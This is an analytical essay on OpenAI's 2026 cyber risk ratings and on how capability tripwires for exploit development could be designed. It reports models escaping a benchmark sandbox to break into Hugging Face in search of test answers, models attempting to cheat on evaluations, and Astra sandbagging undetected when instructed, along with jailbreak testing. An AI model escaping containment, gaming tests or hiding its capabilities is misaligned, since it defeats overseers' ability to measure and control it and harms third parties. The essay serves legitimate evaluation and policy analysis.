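OpenAI applied both of its cyber thresholds in 2026. In February, it treated a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time. In July, models it was testing broke into another company's systems. In September, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

| Model | Date | OpenAI's cyber rating | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
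| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High | Very capable, but short of the threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Treated as High | OpenAI could not rule High out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Treated as High | Could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | Found and exploited new flaws in well-protected systems without guidance |

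### The first High rating

OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in November 2025, even though scores on capture-the-flag puzzles had risen from 27% to 76%, but it expected its models to cross the threshold soon. In December it decided to plan as though each new model could reach High. This gave it time to start designing an access programme for vetted defenders before it had a model that needed one. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced the programme.

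Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios at the time that the main driver was models' ability to work for long periods. Matin expected any defended environment to catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but treated it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use it for ordinary programming. OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets customers run a model at scale, and reserved the riskiest security work for vetted professionals.

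The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing this model without safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the ambiguous requirement for these safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model.

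OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that kind of autonomy, but the company had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. California's Department of Justice would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI may well be right about what it originally meant. But it published the narrower reading together with the model that benefited from it, and the reading depended on an ability that OpenAI could not measure well. The reading is also somewhat at odds with Matin's remark two months earlier that long periods of work were driving the increase in risk. The Midas Project's best argument was about timing. A company can easily clarify an ambiguous rule before it has a product waiting, but outsiders will struggle to tell a later clarification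 from an exception.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI also treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, because in tests the model could find flaws and build pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 9 July 2026). Irregular, in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found it only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5.

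Two days after the date on that system card, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them on the *ExploitGym* benchmark to measure how well they could hack. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers. They also got into a few accounts on other services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team noticed the unusual activity on its own side.

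OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it later said it had never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

OpenAI concluded that the abilities its models had shown in simulations also worked against real systems. In that statement, it did not rate the prototype or say that it had underestimated either model. On 7 August it still described Sol as High.

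Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone, though the details would have been hard to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network. The institute had also described a model that received an impossible challenge by mistake and tried to get into the testers' infrastructure.

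The system card's description of Sol is hard to reconcile with a successful attack on a real company two days later, but the description could still be accurate. The prototype may have done the most difficult parts, and OpenAI may not count the systems involved as hardened. Even so, a model rated below Critical took part in a serious attack that nobody had asked for.

The incident also showed that testing for a threshold can be dangerous. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that its production safeguards would have prevented the intrusion, but it had switched them off for the evaluation. Developers therefore need to contain a model during testing as though it might be much more capable than its last rating indicated.

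### Astra and the August pause

On the night of 6 August, four weeks after the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It based this on test results that were a few days old, and announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the model's weights. It also began automatically monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, even during training. If the monitors flagged something risky, a security team could intervene.

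The company also delayed the release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this could be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

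The threshold doesn't explain all of this response. OpenAI says it began the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident, to make its training systems more secure. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, its staff had also told a security conference that they were deliberately slowing research for the same reason. The threshold was more clearly responsible for the extra restrictions on Astra and the delay to its release. Without the incident a few weeks before, OpenAI might have responded less forcefully.

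OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September.

### What the Critical rating was based on

OpenAI needed new tests to assess Astra. By September it had retired the tests it used for the High threshold, including its internal capture-the-flag exercises, because they were saturated.

Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench* even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but what it had learned about old flaws during training may have inflated the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task on which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to take over the program. The scoring was also generous, since Astra had five attempts at each flaw and needed only one complete attack for full marks.

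On OpenAI's newer set of 20 Chrome flaws, Astra's success rate was 39%. The drop from 100% looks like strong evidence that the older score was inflated, but part of the drop could come from how the tests were scored. If 39% is Astra's average success rate on a single attempt, then in five attempts it would exploit at least once anywhere from 39% of the flaws, if it always succeeds on the same ones, to about 92%, if it has the same chance on every flaw.

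Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin on other tests.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Breaking through software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

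OpenAI's definition of Critical requires zero-day exploits or new kinds of attack on hardened targets, so a high score on known flaws can't establish that rating by itself. Sandbox Bench is more relevant because all but one of its flaws were zero-days. While working on the 20 recent Chrome flaws, Astra also found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test.

The most direct evidence came from tests by OpenAI's security experts, who set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints about where to look. They stepped in only to keep the tests safe and check the results.

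After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realised that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. That exploit works only if the attacker already has access to the machine.

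Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 17% for Sol, and found zero-days in databases, browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category. In one of Astra's successful browser attacks, the browser's sandbox had been turned off for the test.

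The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the targets and test conditions differed. For example, Astra had web access in OpenAI's expert tests, while Irregular reported testing without public internet access. But Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts described successful attacks on only two. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular's findings and argued that Astra was still High. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which was sensible given how much Astra had improved in a few weeks.

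### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, which Axios had described in December 2025 as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. The rating and the release conflict less than they seem to, because the rating is for what the model can do without safeguards, and the framework allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

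OpenAI had to guard against both people using Astra for attacks and Astra carrying out attacks that nobody had requested. To prevent misuse by people, it blocked exploit creation for ordinary users and initially gave advanced cyber access only to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access later to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

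An attacker might still get past these restrictions with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's main set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models. Automated searches also found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them, and four outside companies then reported no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

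The restrictions hinder defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would block some legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The automatic monitors can also stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security.

OpenAI dealt with the second danger by training Astra to respect security restrictions and extending its monitoring to customers' use of the model. It tested the training by giving models very hard *ExploitGym* tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although OpenAI warns that this does not prove it will behave reliably elsewhere.

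OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. There is no sign that Astra did this in its cyber tests, where it scored high enough for the top rating. But if developers cannot tell whether a future model is deliberately underperforming, a low score would be weaker evidence that it is safe.

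OpenAI also had a lot of freedom to decide which safeguards were adequate, because it was still revising its framework in August. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then reviewed an internal report on Astra's safeguards, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient for release. The public has only a summary of that report.

### Did the threshold catch the jump in time?

Of the four conditions for catching a jump, the threshold did well on scope and testing. It covered Astra because of what the model could do, so nobody needed to know its training compute. The tests were hard enough to distinguish Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only because OpenAI had replaced the saturated ones.

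OpenAI raised the alarm 27 days before release, early enough to delay the launch and strengthen the safeguards but too late to cover all internal use. Staff were already working with Astra on 7 August, since there was work to pause. Training can also be risky when a model practises hacking with access to real tools. OpenAI has since required Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use and to spend an initial period under restrictions. That evaluation checks how a model behaves, so OpenAI would still need an early exploit test to measure how much damage a badly behaved model could do.

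The threshold also led OpenAI to tighten security, which was burdensome. It began 25 days before it confirmed the Critical rating, because its policy applied as soon as it could not rule that rating out. Waiting for confirmation would have taken up nearly all the time between the first alarm and the release.

OpenAI's experts and leaders had to judge what counted as a hardened system and whether the evidence was strong enough, and no single score triggered the response to Astra. OpenAI used its judgement to respond more strictly to Astra, but in February it had also used its judgement to release GPT-5.3-Codex without the additional safeguards that the Midas Project thought the company had promised. How well the threshold works therefore depends largely on who can challenge OpenAI's decisions.

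Irregular ran its own tests of Astra's abilities with OpenAI's cooperation, which provided an important outside check. In August, OpenAI also promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing the model, and the administration did review it. The research groups METR and Redwood Research agreed to assess how the models in the Hugging Face incident behaved, but Astra was not one of those models. OpenAI did not need any of these organisations to agree with its rating or approve its safeguards before it released Astra.

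## How would a tripwire for a single domain work, and what would it miss?

A tripwire is a test result in one domain, set in advance, that triggers a predetermined response. For example, a company could promise that if a model can take over a browser's JavaScript engine through ten known flaws, it will not put the model on general sale until outsiders have checked the safeguards. This leaves less to judgement than the Critical threshold that OpenAI applied to Astra.

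### Choosing what to measure

The designer of a tripwire starts with a threat model, an account of who could use the ability and what harm they could do. The ability has to be measurable, and the alarm level has to be below the level considered dangerous. The rule must also state when the tests happen, who runs them and what the developer has to do if the alarm goes off. Companies have tended to leave some of this out. Anthropic left out an alarm level for hacking, and OpenAI at first left out the safeguards for a Critical model.

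Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests five criteria for choosing which ability a tripwire should test for. The ability must have a plausible route to harm, and the safeguards against it must be hard enough to require preparation. Without those safeguards, there should be a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The description must be specific enough to guide a test, and the ability must be one that could arrive fairly soon. Fraud might fail the damage criterion, since banks would probably strengthen their defences after the first incidents.

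Karnofsky proposes six tripwires:

- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- greatly improving the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
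- automating AI research, or greatly speeding it up

The fifth describes much of what Mythos Preview could do, and Karnofsky published it 16 months before Anthropic announced that model. He thought the case for it was weaker than for some of the others. Software makers might use the same ability to fix flaws first, and a working exploit is only part of a damaging attack. On the other hand, two exploits did much of the work in the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

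He pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For software flaws, experienced researchers would get early access to a model, and testers would measure how much faster the researchers found and exploited flaws with it. If a model does well on a limit eval, no harder test is available to show that it is safe, so the developer should assume that it may have the dangerous ability. Tests that are easier to run can cover skills that the limit eval requires, since a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

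### From a test result to a probability of harm

Even a tripwire that measures the right ability needs a numerical threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, complain that companies' cyber thresholds rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. A few companies are more precise. The start-up Magic sets its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find and exploit. OpenAI proposed a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks in its 2023 draft, but later dropped the figure.

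Jackson and colleagues belong to a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that published recommendations on "intolerable" AI risks in 2025. The group argued that a threshold should account for many threat scenarios and the harm each could cause, because a model's abilities are only part of the risk. In their 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to combine these factors.

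A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts connected by arrows. Each fact has several possible states, each with a probability, and an arrow means that one fact affects the probability of another. In the paper's phishing example, a model's command of language affects how convincing a fraudulent email is, and email filters affect whether it gets through. Both change the chance that an employee opens it. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result, software updates the probabilities throughout the network.

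The paper does not calculate a probability of harm, but an invented example for exploit development shows how to do so. Suppose that 10% of new models can reliably attack hardened software. A capable model passes a test 90% of the time. Other models pass 15% of the time, perhaps because they remember published attacks. Of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 capable ones pass, and so do 135 of the other 900. A model that passes therefore has a 90 in 225, or 40%, chance of being capable.

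Suppose also that the chance of a major cyberattack in the next year is 1% unless attackers get a capable model. If they get one, the chance is 30% if defenders are slow to install fixes and 5% if they are quick. Defenders have a 60% chance of being slow, so the average chance of an attack if attackers have a capable model is 20%. Attackers have a 90% chance of getting a model that is on general sale and a 10% chance of getting one that only selected partners can use.

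A capable model on general sale therefore brings an 18.1% chance of a major attack (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1%). If the developer knows only that the model passed the test, the chance is 7.8% (0.4 × 18.1% + 0.6 × 1%).

| Test result | Release | Chance the model is capable | Chance of a major attack within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | General sale | 10% | 2.7% |
| Failed | General sale | 1.3% | 1.2% |
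| Passed | General sale | 40% | 7.8% |
| Passed | Selected partners only | 40% | 1.8% |

If a regulator allowed a risk of up to 5%, the developer of a model that passed could share it with selected partners but could not put it on general sale. With a simple cut-off on the test score, the regulator can't distinguish between these two kinds of release.

However, the answer depends heavily on guesses. If the chance of an attack when defenders are slow is 15% instead of 30%, the risk from general sale falls from 7.8% to 4.6%, which the regulator would allow. Nobody has the data to choose between 15% and 30%, and a developer eager to release its model would prefer 15%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree and that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. For now, such a network is probably more useful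 for deciding where to set an alarm than for deciding whether to act on one when a product is awaiting release.

### A worked tripwire for exploit development

The five tiers of *ExploitBench* suit a tripwire with two alarms. The first could go off when a model gains some control inside the sandbox of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the second when it reaches memory outside the sandbox. The cut-offs and responses below are invented.

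| Part | Exploit-development tripwire |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Attackers use the model to turn published browser fixes into working attacks before users update |
| Measured ability | The number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reaches a given tier in three attempts |
| First alarm | Some control inside the sandbox on at least 10 flaws |
| Second alarm | Access to memory outside the sandbox on at least 2 flaws |
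| Danger level | Full code execution on at least 10 flaws |
| Schedule | Before staff use a new model, after any further training on security work, and before release |
| Tester | A government institute or an independent company |
| Response to the first alarm | Test every later version before staff use it, protect the weights better and prepare a programme for defenders |
| Response to the second alarm | Give access only to vetted defenders until outside testers have checked the safeguards |

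The response to the second alarm has to include a ban on publishing the model's weights. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that anyone with a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

The next table applies the tripwire to the nine models in the *ExploitBench* study. Each figure is the highest count across the different ways of running the test.

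| Model | Control inside the sandbox | Memory outside the sandbox | Full code execution | Alarms set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 27 | 18 | Both |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 | 1 | Both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 0 | 0 | First |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 1 | 0 | First |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | First |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
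| MiniMax M2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two days later. Testing Sonnet 4.6 on its release day would have set off the first alarm seven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Testing Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, might have extended the warning to nearly nine weeks. The nine models in the table don't include Opus 4.6, but Cheng and colleagues report that progress inside the sandbox began with it.

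Seven weeks is a useful amount of time. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its own alarm. But Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, only one to three weeks after the first alarm would have come.

No other company's model would have set off the second alarm in time to give warning. GPT-5.5 also set it off, but OpenAI released it after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview passed the second alarm and the danger level at the same time. In the runs without automatic prompts, it got outside the sandbox on 21 flaws and achieved full code execution on 18 of them. A model that can escape the sandbox can apparently complete most attacks, so the second alarm leaves very little margin before the danger level.

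The second alarm would have given a warning only if someone had tested Mythos Preview during its six weeks of internal use. Even then, the result might have depended on which version they tested, because an early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, and GPT-5.5 found exactly the number of flaws needed to set off the alarm.

The result also depends on how the test is run. When the software prompted models to keep going, GPT-5.5's count inside the sandbox rose from 13 flaws to 22, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its attempts early. Sonnet 4.6's count fell from 10 to 9. If the tripwire had used only the prompted runs, neither Gemini nor Sonnet would have set off the first alarm. It is safer to run the test in several ways and use the highest score.

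### The advantage of hindsight

Nobody could have run this tripwire in February, because Lee and Brumley published *ExploitBench* on 15 May, more than five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI says the jump now shows clearly in its cyber index because harder benchmarks came out afterwards.

The cut-offs also benefit from hindsight, since it is easy to choose good ones when the scores are already known. The first alarm doesn't depend much on the exact cut-off. At least one model would have set it off about seven weeks before the announcement with any cut-off from 1 to 16 flaws, though a cut-off of 17 or more would have given no warning.

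Someone could probably have built a similar test sooner. The flaws and their fixes were public, Google was already offering $10,000 for the first working exploit for each flaw, and the sandbox was an obvious place for a tripwire. But before 2026 there was little reason to pay for a test that almost every model would have scored near zero on at the upper tiers. Karnofsky's limit evals would provide a reason, because they are meant to be ready before any model can pass them.

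Experts might still have set the danger level badly. Lee and Brumley describe cases where experienced researchers expected a flaw to yield much less than Mythos Preview eventually got from it. The tripwire would also soon have stopped being useful, because Astra had saturated the test by September.

### The 10^23 FLOP rule for biology

Lawmakers have not set a compute threshold specifically for hacking, but the United States briefly had one for biology. President Biden's 2023 order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model weights.

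The order did not explain the lower figure. The likely reason is that a specialised model doesn't use computation to learn languages, history or programming, so it can become very good at biology with much less training, and a general threshold would miss it. The rule ended when President Trump revoked the order, and neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 has an equivalent.

At least three models have used more than 10^23 FLOP in training. xTrimoPGLM, from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, and ESM3, from the American start-up EvolutionaryScale, were trained on proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, was trained on DNA. In the table, ESM3's figure comes from its developer and AlphaFold 2's comes from Epoch AI. The others are rough estimates based on each model's size and training data.

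| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^23 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | 3.0 × 10^21 | 0.03 |
| Evo 1 | 2024 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 | 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

All five are below the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the lower one caught models that a general rule would have missed. But compute was a poor guide to danger among biological models, because training data mattered at least as much. Evo 2 used the most compute, yet its developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, and it handled those viruses' genomes poorly.

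In 2025, researchers used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Evo 1 was trained with about an eighth of the compute that the order set as its threshold. These viruses are harmless to people, but a biological tripwire should measure whether a model can help design a working virus. The rule was a reasonable way to decide which developers should report to the government, but a poor substitute for testing what their models could do.

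### Objections to domain tripwires

A tripwire can cover only a danger that somebody has thought of. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, warns that many potential risks have not emerged yet but could do so quickly. A company's training plans may not reveal the next danger, since Anthropic says it never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to develop exploits.

In 2026, though, the jump came in a domain that people had listed. Karnofsky, OpenAI and Meta had all described something close to it by the spring of 2025. Anthropic lacked a fixed alarm and response, which a better list would not have supplied. Developers still need open-ended testing for dangers that nobody has listed. Karnofsky also suggests using skill at AI research as an early sign of research skills in other fields, because developers work hard on it and can measure it fairly easily. This might give some warning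 about robotics or surveillance technology, but it is a weak substitute for testing those skills directly.

Cost is a more practical objection. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of tests on obviously harmless models. It recommends using a compute threshold to choose which models to test.

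For exploit development, the cost of computation is lower than this suggests. A full run of *ExploitBench* consists of 123 attempts, three for each flaw. Multiplying by the average cost of an attempt without prompts gives these totals:

| Model | Average cost per attempt | Cost of 123 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $203.93 | about $25,100 |
| GPT-5.5 | $51.40 | about $6,300 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $35.45 | about $4,400 |
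| GLM 5.1 | $6.49 | about $800 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.77 | about $95 |

The models that made the least progress were also the cheapest to test, so a small developer with a modest model would usually pay little. A screening test with one attempt at each of ten flaws would cost about $65 for a model like GLM 5.1. A full run takes only a few hours with enough computers working in parallel.

These figures leave out the cost of the engineers who set up the test and the experts who try to draw out more of the model's ability. Tests in other domains can also cost far more. Karnofsky's limit eval for biological weapons would have novices carry out safe laboratory work of similar difficulty, with and without a model's help. Few start-ups could afford that, so Transformer's argument is much stronger for biology than for hacking.

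Published tests create another problem, because developers can train on them. This usually makes a model look better than it is, but with a test of exploit development it may also make the model more dangerous by teaching it the skill the test is meant to detect. *ExploitBench*'s code is public, and its automatic grading is well suited to reinforcement learning, as Lee and Brumley themselves point out. The obvious remedy is to publish the method and the alarm levels but keep the tasks secret, and to replace them regularly with tasks based on recent flaws.

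Good grading can prevent some cheating. *ExploitBench* changes the relevant memory addresses in every round, so a model can't succeed by copying an address from a published attack. An audit of the runs without prompts found 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit for using them. Models can still reuse techniques they remember, as human attackers can.

A developer that wants to avoid an alarm has an incentive to make its model score badly. It could train the model to fail the known tasks, or test it with poor tools. Outside testers with secret tasks would make this harder. Deliberate underperformance by the model itself is harder to handle, since OpenAI found that Astra could do it undetected when told to. Testers can look for a hacking score far below what the model's programming ability would predict, or give the model a little extra training on the task and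 see whether its score rises sharply. Neither check is reliable enough to prove that a low score is genuine.

Finally, people may stop responding to an alarm that is often false. Five of the nine models in the worked example set off the first alarm, but only Mythos Preview reached the danger level. If the first alarm had stopped all five releases, developers would soon have lobbied to remove it. It therefore has to trigger measures, such as more frequent testing and better security, that are light enough to be worthwhile even when the model proves harmless.

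A second test can remove many false alarms before anyone takes expensive measures. Suppose testers examine 100 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and their test flags both but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. About 10 of its 12 alarms are false. If a different test also catches both dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, only about one harmless model will fail both tests. In practice, the mistakes will often be related, for instance because a model has memorised material that helps with both tests, so the second test would remove fewer false alarms.

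### Five designs compared

The next table compares five designs on cost and on the four conditions for catching a jump. In the layered design, inexpensive filters select which models get domain tests.

| Design | Does it cover the model? | Does it reveal the jump? | Is it early enough? | Does it require action? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes for large models; often not for small, specialised ones | No | Yes, known before training | Only if the rule adds duties | Very low |
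| General capability index | Often not if the model is strong in only one field | Barely | Only once the model can take the tests | Only if the rule adds duties | Moderate |
| Developer's size or spending | Yes for large companies; not for small ones | No | Yes, known before training | Only if the rule adds duties | Very low |
| Domain tripwire for every model | Yes, if the developer comes forward | Yes, in a listed domain with a hard enough test | Yes, if testing comes before use | Yes | Low per model for hacking; high for biology |
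| Layered scheme | Yes, if any filter selects the model | Yes, with the same limits as the tripwire | Yes, if testing comes before use | Yes | Filters for all models, full tests for a few |

Compute thresholds are also the easiest to put into practice. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that compute thresholds face no technological obstacles, while capability thresholds still need significant work.

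Transformer says spending and user numbers are worse filters than compute because they are less closely related to a model's performance. That is a good reason not to rank models by them, but spending can still be a sensible way to decide which companies have duties, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. However, a rule based only on company size would exempt a small laboratory that found a much better way to train models for hacking.

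The layered scheme is the most promising of the five, but relying on a single filter is risky because a model that the filter doesn't flag never takes the test. In the invented population discussed earlier, giving one model in 20 extra hacking skill raised the share missed by a low general trigger from about 1% to 8%.

It would work better to use several filters and require a full test of any model that meets at least one. The filters could include high training compute, a high general score, further training on security work, and a good result on the ten-flaw screening test. The compute filter would probably have selected Mythos Preview, and the security training filter would have selected GLM-5.3 whatever its size. Screening a thousand models at GLM 5.1's cost would take about $65,000 in compute, roughly the price of two or three full runs on a model like Mythos Preview.

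The filters still depend on somebody knowing that the model exists. A small team could download an open-weight model, train it to develop exploits and tell no one. None of the five designs would catch the resulting model, although a tripwire on the original model could have kept its weights from becoming public if testers had allowed for what further training might add.
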